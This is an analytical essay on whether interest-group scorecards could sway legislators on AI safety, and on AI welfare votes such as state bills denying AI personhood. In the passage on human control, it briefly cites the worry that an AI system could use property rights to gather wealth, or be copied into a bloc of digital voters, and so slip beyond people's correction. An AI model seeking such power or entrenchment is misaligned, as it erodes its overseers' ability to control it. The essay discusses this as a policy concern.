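The existing ratings probably won't change many votes. Newsweek and the small websites mostly describe what members have already done, and a member who dislikes the result risks little more than embarrassment. In Uganda, even presenting scores directly to constituents at meetings improved councilors' work only in competitive seats, and few American voters are likely to have heard of airiskrecord.org.

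Even a scorecard backed by money or activists would be unlikely to change many votes where party leaders have taken a firm position. Overriding state AI laws is becoming such an issue for House Republicans. Steve Scalise, the majority leader, told CNBC that it was "going to be the foundation of anything we do." If the House votes on it again, most Republicans will probably follow their leaders, much as they did on the infrastructure bill in 2021.

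Scorecards seem more likely to change votes in committee. The Energy and Commerce Committee kept the ban on state laws by 29 to 24, so three members could have reversed the result by switching sides. Few voters follow committee votes, and a member who breaks with the party there may attract less attention than one who does so on the floor. But leaders choose committee members partly for their reliability, and the two Democrats who voted for the CLARITY Act in committee did so because of a late deal rather than a scorecard grade.

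Cosponsorship should be even easier to influence, but Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues found that endorsements attracted cosponsors mainly when they came from well-connected groups. A new AI safety group probably won't have those connections, so it might gain more supporters for the Hawley–Blumenthal bill by persuading a large consumer or veterans' organization to endorse it than by offering points on its own scorecard.

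The members most open to influence should be those who haven't settled on a view, and there are probably many of them. Roe's survey found no substantial statements on AI from 151 members. For NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, the journalist Anusha Mathur found enough evidence to classify only 256 members, less than half of Congress, as critical of AI, positive or mixed. But some of the members who stay silent may have firm views and good reasons to keep them quiet.

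Part of Mathur's project was also close to a test of how offices react to a rating. She emailed every member to ask whether they agreed with her classification. Communications staff for Democrats in the "critical" group anxiously called, emailed and texted to say that their bosses had more nuanced views. She moved about a dozen Democrats out of that group. One was Dave Min of California, who had warned earlier in the year that AI could lead to "a revolution on our hands". He now sent a statement that also praised the "tremendous innovation" AI was unleashing.

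So at least some offices care how people classify them on AI, even when the classifier is a journalist with no campaign money. But they changed their wording, and there is no evidence that Min or anyone else will vote differently. Mathur also had no comparison group. Several of these Democrats evidently didn't want to look like critics of AI companies, which might surprise an AI safety group that expected Democrats to welcome a high grade for such criticism. Some may have been thinking of the super PACs, while others may sincerely hold mixed views that a single label can't express.

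### Does AI already divide the parties?

If members' views on AI depended on party as much as their LCV scores do, a scorecard could persuade almost nobody. The evidence on whether they do is mixed. Mathur found that nearly 70 percent of the Republicans she could classify were positive about AI and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats were critical. Fewer than 15 percent of either party took the other party's usual side. Calculated from her figures, roughly four in five of the members with a positive view were Republicans, and about the same share of the critics were Democrats.

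Newsweek looked at the same Congress and concluded that AI does not divide it neatly. Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers, which Newsweek labels "Lean Booster", and Democrats averaged 1.97, according to *Newsweek Reports on AI Scorecard, FlyDubai Diversion and Delayed Tennessee Execution* (2026). *Newsweek Maps Congress on AI as Putin Aide Warns on Trade* (2026) reports a gap of only half a point on national security, with Democrats at 3.9 and Republicans at 4.4. Members of both parties want to compete with China.

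Roe's survey suggests how the two findings fit together. It names 21 members who take AGI seriously, ten of them Republicans, so Republicans are about as likely as Democrats to expect very powerful AI. But Roe describes ten of the 11 Democrats and independents on the list as at least somewhat concerned about safety, compared with at most four of the ten Republicans. The other Republicans mainly worry about losing a race with China. The numbers are small, and an AI model reading a few quotations could easily misplace several members.

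Whether AI looks partisan therefore depends on the issue. The parties divide quite sharply over building data centers and regulating companies, but barely over competing with China. Testing the most dangerous models may or may not become a partisan issue. Sponsors from both parties have introduced bills to require it, but members have not yet had to vote on them.

This is a better situation for a scorecard than the League of Conservation Voters now faces, and it resembles the one around 1980, when Newt Gingrich outscored Al Gore. But the parties have moved apart quickly. As recently as 2024, a House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats agreed on 85 recommendations. Mathur quotes Representative Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, as saying that much of the bipartisanship on AI had "ground to a halt" in his three years in Congress. A group that hopes to influence undecided members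 may have only one or two Congresses to do so.

### How an AI safety scorecard could mislead

Rating members on their statements encourages them to make more statements. A policy worker who read Roe's survey warned that a politician can express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it. Center for American Progress Action, a liberal group, gives examples. John James, a Michigan Republican who sat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, voted to keep the ban on state and local AI laws and later described his position on data centers as "Number one, local control." His colleague Tom Barrett, who had voted for the budget bill that contained the ban, ran ads promising to protect local control.

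Counting votes more heavily only partly solves this. OpenPolicy AI's *Jon Ossoff*, a profile of the Georgia Democrat, lists weights of 1.0 for a floor vote and 0.4 for a press release. Suppose a senator casts one vote against safety, scored 0, and issues ten press releases in favor of it, each scored 1. If the site simply takes a weighted average, the senator's score is 4 divided by 5, or 80 percent, and more press releases would raise it further.

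The best reason to grade statements is that there isn't much else to grade yet. A public statement also gives activists something to quote when a vote comes, and members don't like to look inconsistent. A scorer could keep this benefit by publishing two grades, one for words and one for actions, and leaving the second blank until a member has acted. Barrett would then have a good grade for words and a bad one for actions. The comparison wouldn't be perfectly fair, since he was voting on a huge budget bill that he may have supported for its tax cuts.

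The same problem would arise with any bill that a group treated as the test of who cares about safety. The Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune draft combined a new federal duty on AI companies with an override of state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). One senator might vote no because she thinks the state laws are stronger than the federal duty. Another might dislike all AI regulation but vote yes because he would accept a weak federal duty to get rid of fifty sets of state rules. If a safety group scored the final vote, the second senator would get the better grade.

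A group could reasonably answer that senators have to vote on the bill in front of them, and that it weighed the bill's parts and decided a yes vote was right. Political bargains always involve packages, so a group that refused to score any compromise would have nothing to score. But it should at least publish its reasoning, perhaps with a rubric like EPIC's, and it could score an amendment to remove the override separately from final passage. That would distinguish the two senators if the amendment got a vote, though party leaders can often prevent one. The group could also announce in advance which provisions the final text must contain to win its support. Otherwise it might give credit for a bill even though negotiators had removed its main provisions the night before.

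The 99–1 vote has the opposite defect. It was about a single question, but every senator except Tillis voted the same way, so almost all of them got the same credit for it on the ACLU's 2025 scorecard. Many Republicans may have voted yes only because the ban was already doomed. Mathur writes that critics had condemned it so widely that Senate Republicans almost seemed to have no choice. The vote may therefore greatly overstate how many senators would protect state AI laws if the result were in doubt.

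The 2025 vote to remove the ban is still worth recording. If a senator who voted to remove it votes for a similar ban in 2027, a challenger can easily point to the earlier vote and demand an explanation. Including lopsided votes also reduces artificial extremism, in which scores make members look further apart than they are. A scorer who wants to tell members apart could count the vote in the total but publish the 29–24 committee vote beside it for the members who took part.

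AI models and the software around them also make mistakes. OpenPolicy AI gives nine senators a score of 30 percent, including Cruz and two Democrats, Tammy Baldwin and Tina Smith. All nine voted to remove the ban on state laws. Tillis, the only senator who voted to keep it, scores 49. Some of these scores may be based on other evidence, but the site reports only 26 percent confidence for eight of the nine, which suggests it had very little.

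Ossoff's profile shows how such errors can happen. The site dates the July 2025 vote to July 2001, and a press release about a June 2023 hearing to February 2026. Its formula gives older evidence less weight, so these dates would make the vote count far too little and the press release too much. The press release appears to be the only basis for his scores on two of the five principles, 80 for safety and 50 for accountability. His overall score of 81 matches the plain average of the five principles, so raising his accountability score from 50 to 90 would raise the overall score by 8 points.

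Human graders make mistakes too. C4IP accidentally left six bills out of its 2026 scorecard, and the NRA's graders don't explain how they reach their grades. Anyone can find the errors on Ossoff's page because OpenPolicy AI publishes the evidence behind each score, and it tells readers to check primary sources. AI models have also improved a great deal since Roe's survey, which used models that were already dated by late 2026. But even if a model misgrades only one member in 20, about 22 of the 435 House members will have the wrong grade, and any of their offices could use the mistake to discredit the whole scorecard. Checking every grade by hand, as Amram nearly did for the Senate, would take a few days. Sending each office its draft grade before publication would catch more errors, though Mathur's experience suggests that many replies would be requests for a more flattering label.

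The most serious worry is that a scorecard could help turn AI safety into a Democratic cause. If a group scored the GUARDRAILS Act and data center votes, Republicans would get low grades, and some might decide that AI safety groups were their opponents. Republicans who worry about catastrophic risk, such as Nathaniel Moran of Texas, would find it harder to say so. Roe raised the same concern after finding that most of the members most worried about existential risk were Democrats. The ADA and ACA deliberately used their scores to polarize the parties, and environmental groups ended up with influence in only one party.

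However, scorecards probably had a small part in those changes. Charnock couldn't establish how much the ADA and ACA polarized the parties, and elections, donors and regional shifts would have done more to divide them on the environment. On AI, a few websites have far less influence than a president who calls the danger a hoax or super PACs that have raised over $200 million. The parties may well divide over AI even if nobody grades them. In that case, refusing to publish a scorecard would gain nothing and would give up whatever influence it might have had.

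A cautious group could still design its scorecard to do less harm. It could score testing and incident reporting, which have sponsors in both parties, and leave data centers to other groups. It could rank members against colleagues in their own party and give extra credit for cosponsoring a bill from the other party, as the Chamber of Commerce has done since 2019. Moran and Hawley would then appear near the top of a Republican list instead of in the middle of a mostly Democratic one. But a voter who saw a high rank might think a Republican had a strong record on safety when he was only better than other Republicans.

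## AI welfare: what a scorecard would have to grade

Groups that rate Congress on AI safety have few votes to score, and no group appears to rate individual legislators on AI welfare. AI welfare means the interests of AI systems themselves, if they can have any. The most likely publisher of such a scorecard, the Sentient AI Protection and Advocacy Network (SAPAN), rates governments instead. But state legislators have begun casting votes that SAPAN might want to score, mostly on bills to deny AI systems legal personhood.

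### Ratings of governments

Tony Rost started SAPAN in late 2023 to prepare governments for the possibility that AI systems will one day be able to suffer. SAPAN doesn't claim that current systems are sentient, but it wants governments to have rules ready before the question becomes urgent. Its Artificial Welfare Index compares 30 governments on "recognition, governance, and legal frameworks", as Rost put it in a forum post.

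Rost also scored 31 jurisdictions in *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026). The United Kingdom came first with 49 out of 100, partly because a 2022 law set up a committee to examine how government policy affects sentient animals. Every jurisdiction scored highest on research and lowest on the readiness of its professions. A language model helped with the scoring, and experts reviewed the results.

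These indexes put little pressure on individual politicians. Policy makes up 20 percent of the readiness score, so if Congress passed a law that cut the American policy score by 10 points, the national total would fall by only 2 points, and readers couldn't tell which members had voted for the law. The index also measures national readiness, so a Tennessee state senator's vote on a bill would hardly affect it.

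A government index can measure things that legislators never vote on, such as the quality of a country's research. It may also embarrass ministers whose countries rank below their neighbors. But voters or donors who wanted to punish someone for a low score wouldn't know whom to blame, while a scorecard of legislators would identify individuals.

### The exclusion bills

The only real voting record an AI welfare group could score comes from exclusion bills, state bills that deny AI systems legal personhood or declare them not conscious. Legal personhood is the ability to hold legal rights and duties, and corporations already have it. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counted exclusion bills in 12 states between 2022 and September 1, 2026. Four states had enacted one.

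| State and year | House vote | What the law does |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2022 | 50–17 | Bars personhood for AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" |
| North Dakota, 2023 | 85–5 | Leaves the same things out of the definition of "person" |
| Utah, 2024 | 58–11 | Bars government bodies from granting or recognizing personhood in AI and ten other categories |
| Tennessee, 2026 | 93–2 | Leaves AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines out of the definition of "person" |

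None of the four laws mentions consciousness. Two of them are milder than bans on AI personhood, which is how AI Frontiers describes all four. Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) points out that North Dakota's legislators removed the prohibition from their bill and passed only a definition for interpreting state law. Tennessee's law, as FastDemocracy summarizes it, is also only a definition. Bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would go further and declare AI systems non-sentient, but none had become law by September.

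Across the four lower houses, 286 members voted yes and 35 voted no. The record in Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022) lists each member's vote by name and shows a Senate vote of 30 to 5. In the House, all 12 Democrats and five Republicans voted no. Utah's Senate passed its bill 19 to 6 along party lines, according to KSL's *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback*.

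Those two bills also covered animals and rivers, and many Democrats may have been thinking of those. Tennessee's bill covered only AI and other machines. The state's House has 75 Republicans, so at least 18 Democrats must have voted yes. Six senators opposed the bill, though. Oklahoma's House passed a bill against AI personhood 94 to 2 in March 2026. Few legislators in either party seem to want to be on record supporting rights for software.

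Defeating any of these bills with a scorecard would have been hard. Utah's bill needed 15 of the state's 29 senators and had 19, so at least five supporters would have had to switch. In Idaho's Senate, 13 supporters would have had to switch.

The Idaho Freedom Foundation, a conservative group that scores the state's legislators, supported an exclusion bill, House Bill 720, giving it a rating of +1 the day before the House passed it. The foundation's analyst argued that property rights include the right to own and control "animals, natural resources and technology" (Miller, 2022). There is no sign that the rating changed a vote. But an Idaho Republican who voted no to please an AI welfare group would risk a worse score from a conservative group that can probably do more harm in a primary.

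### What the sponsors wanted

The Idaho sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, a tree that owned itself and a brothel staffed by robots, according to Liebman. Utah's sponsor, Walt Brooks, was mostly reacting to lawsuits on behalf of animals and nature. "A person is a person, and a tree is not," he told the legislature (quoted in Kalantry 2025, *Legal Personhood of Potential People*). Environmentalists opposed his bill because they thought legal personhood might help get more water to the Great Salt Lake.

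Later sponsors were more interested in AI. In Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), Representative Michele Reneau cited chatbots that ran for office and people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to a chatbot. Senator Mark Pody wanted a line between AI and "God-created life". Oklahoma's sponsor, Cody Maynard, told Straight Arrow News that companies shouldn't be able to "shift off any accidents onto the AI".

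*Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, an essay by researchers who studied all these bills, sorts the motives behind them into religion, liability, child safety and a reaction against environmentalism. It also reports that the bills had met almost no organized opposition.

### One vote on several questions

A legislator who votes for an exclusion bill may have no view on whether an AI system could suffer. Three sources describe North Dakota's bill differently. Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* (2023) traced it to fears that digital systems would replace human government. NDCAN's *House Bill 1361*, an advocacy group's case for the bill, complained of declining respect for human life and of campaigns to make bodies of water legal persons. The Pet Advocacy Network's *North Dakota Legislative Overview* (2023) listed it as a ban on animal personhood. An AI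 welfare group that graded the 85 members who voted yes would be attributing to them a fourth position, which many had probably never considered.

Bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri have the same problem because they used Utah's list of 11 categories, which puts AI beside weather and astronomical objects, as Rost reports in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*. The Washington sponsor introduced the bill three months after voters in Everett gave a river legal rights. A legislator from a farming district could easily vote yes because of the river rather than AI.

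Missouri has also considered a bill, the House of Representatives' *HB 1746*, that would declare AI systems non-sentient, deny them personhood and prevent anyone from marrying one. A member who opposed only the first provision could vote against it only by voting against all three, and a challenger could then accuse that member of supporting marriage to chatbots.

Even a vote solely on personhood is weak evidence of a legislator's views on AI welfare. Idaho denies personhood to animals, yet it punishes people who abuse them. A legislator could consistently want the same arrangement for AI, with rules against cruelty but no right to sue or own property. If the group counted every yes vote as wrong, that legislator would get the same grade as someone who thought the idea of AI suffering was absurd.

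Amendments are another source of error. Tennessee's original bill also excluded AI from the legal meaning of "life" and "natural person". The Senate replaced that text on April 6, 2026 and passed only the narrower definition of "person", according to LegiList's *SB 837*. More than two weeks later, AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) still described the original version. A small group that relied on such a tracker would have graded senators on text they had removed. It might also have given a zero to a senator who worked to narrow the bill and then voted for the result.

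### The Humane Scorecard as a model

The nearest model is the Humane Scorecard, which the political affiliate of the Humane Society of the United States (now Humane World for Animals) created to grade members of Congress on animal protection. It faces a similar shortage of votes because many animal bills, including some that become law, never get a roll call. In 2019, for example, Congress made some extreme forms of animal cruelty a federal crime without a recorded vote in either chamber.

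The Humane Scorecard therefore counts cosponsorships and letters as well as votes. Members can earn credit, for instance, by signing a joint letter to request money for enforcing animal protection laws. This lets the group distinguish members who help with a bill from those who merely don't object when it passes.

There is no good evidence that the Humane Scorecard changes what members do. Members with high scores may simply care about animals, and their staff might have signed the same letters even if the scorecard hadn't counted them. As with the NEA and the Chamber of Commerce, credit for cosponsorship could plausibly attract a few more cosponsors. The group could test whether credit matters by announcing it for a random half of its letters and comparing how many members sign those letters with how many sign the rest.

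An AI welfare group could copy this method by drafting a bill for a commission on AI sentience and counting its cosponsors. Suppose ten of the 93 Tennessee House members who voted for the exclusion bill cosponsored such a bill. All 93 would get zero if the group scored only the exclusion bill, but the ten would get 50 if it weighted both bills equally. Readers could then see that those ten were at least open to the question of AI sentience.

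The comparison with animals doesn't hold for voters. Millions of Americans live with a dog or cat, and hardly any politician wants to defend cruelty to one. A member might sign a letter about puppy mills because constituents like puppies. But an AI welfare group would have to persuade members that AI systems might have welfare to protect.

### A grade on an open scientific question

Most scorecards assume that the group knows which vote is right, but even people who care a great deal about AI welfare don't know whether any AI system has it. Rost cites an assessment led by Patrick Butlin that compared AI systems with six scientific theories of consciousness and found no strong candidate for consciousness among current systems. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini think some might already be conscious if consciousness depends on broadcasting information to many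 specialized parts of a system. In a survey of 582 AI researchers, the median estimates of the chance that AI would have subjective experience by 2034 were 25 to 30 percent.

If those researchers are about right, a legislator who votes to declare AI permanently non-conscious is overconfident. But one who thinks today's chatbots aren't conscious probably agrees with most experts. A letter grade would hide that difference unless the group explained what it had marked wrong.

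The group could avoid much of this by scoring how legislators handle uncertainty. In The Regulatory Review, Rost suggests a sunset clause, under which a ban would expire after ten years unless legislators renewed it, or a mandatory review if the science changed materially. A legislator who is quite sure that no current system is conscious could still support either one. None of the bills and laws Rost examined from nine states had such a clause, so the group would first have to find someone to propose one.

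This approach wouldn't satisfy people who support the bans for reasons unrelated to consciousness. Kalantry opposes AI personhood because it could shield developers from liability. If an AI system were a person, someone it harmed might be able to sue only the system, which would have no assets beyond the money or insurance its developer gave it, and that might not be enough. Courts rarely hold a company's owners liable for what it owes, so Kalantry doubts that they would often hold developers liable for harm done by their AI systems.

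This is a strong argument against making AI systems liable in place of companies, but a much weaker one for the exclusion bills, because lawmakers can protect victims more directly. California, for example, prohibits defendants in civil cases from arguing that their AI acted autonomously. That law addresses Maynard's worry about accidents without settling what AI is.

The worry about human control is harder to dismiss. AI Frontiers opposes the bans but concedes that a powerful AI system could use property rights to gather wealth, and that a company could copy a system many times to create a bloc of digital voters. Once AI systems could own property or vote, people might find it very hard to take those rights away. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) accepts that an AI candidate for personhood might appear soon but insists that people would still have a right to protection from it.

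Critics of the bans reply that legal status might make AI safer. AI Frontiers cites the scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who argue that an AI agent able to own property and sign contracts would have something to lose by breaking the law. But a fine deters a corporation because people inside it fear prison or angry shareholders, and nobody yet knows whether an AI agent would respond the same way. AI Frontiers acknowledges this and recommends small trials before anyone decides.

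Critics also argue that a ban could outlast the reasons for it. A legislature can repeal its own statute, so the bans are less final than a grant of rights might be, but old laws can linger. Rost's example is the Dickey Amendment of 1996, which barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from using its money to promote gun control. The amendment didn't ban research on gun violence, but funding for that research fell by 96 percent and took 24 years to recover.

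The critics have the better case against declaring AI non-conscious, because the declaration doesn't protect anyone from harm. Their case against denying personhood for now is weaker, since even AI Frontiers thinks today's language models probably shouldn't have it. A careful AI welfare group might therefore score votes on declaring AI non-conscious but not votes on denying it personhood. That would exclude all four laws states have enacted so far.

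### What the grades would probably do

An AI welfare scorecard would probably not change many votes in the next few years. The NRA could threaten a senator with losing the votes of gun owners who already cared about guns, and Stand With Crypto could at least point to Fairshake's money. An AI welfare group has neither advantage, and a legislator might even use a failing grade from it to win votes.

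Public opinion is less hostile than the roll calls suggest. Rost cites a national survey in which one in five American adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient, and 38 percent supported legal rights for sentient AI. But people who answer a hypothetical survey question may not care enough about the issue to base their vote on it. Legislators deciding on a bill want to know how many constituents will call their office about it, and at the moment probably almost none would.

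Low grades might also do harm. Most of the 93 Tennessee House members who voted yes had probably spent little time on AI consciousness. If a group publicly called them opponents of AI welfare, some would defend their vote and then find it awkward to change their minds if the evidence changed. Others might offer a more balanced statement, as Dave Min's office did when a journalist listed him as critical of AI. No study has tested which response is more common on a subject this new, but a group with almost no leverage has more to lose from making enemies.

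Sponsors might benefit from the scorecard too. Goldberg and colleagues' results raised the possibility that LCV's scores help oil companies find sympathetic legislators, and a list of legislators who voted against AI rights could likewise help religious conservatives find candidates to support. The scorecard would also draw attention to the few who voted no. Some of them may have been trying to protect a river, but the scorecard could present them as advocates for AI.

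For now, an AI welfare group would probably learn more by calling those legislators than by grading them. It could ask each why they voted no and whether they would sponsor a sunset clause or a commission. If several agreed, the group could publish a short list of sponsors and thank them. In the experiment by Griffin, Newman and Nickerson, voters rewarded agreement but barely punished disagreement, which is some reason to prefer praise. The group could add grades later, once legislators have voted on a proposal that is actually about AI welfare.
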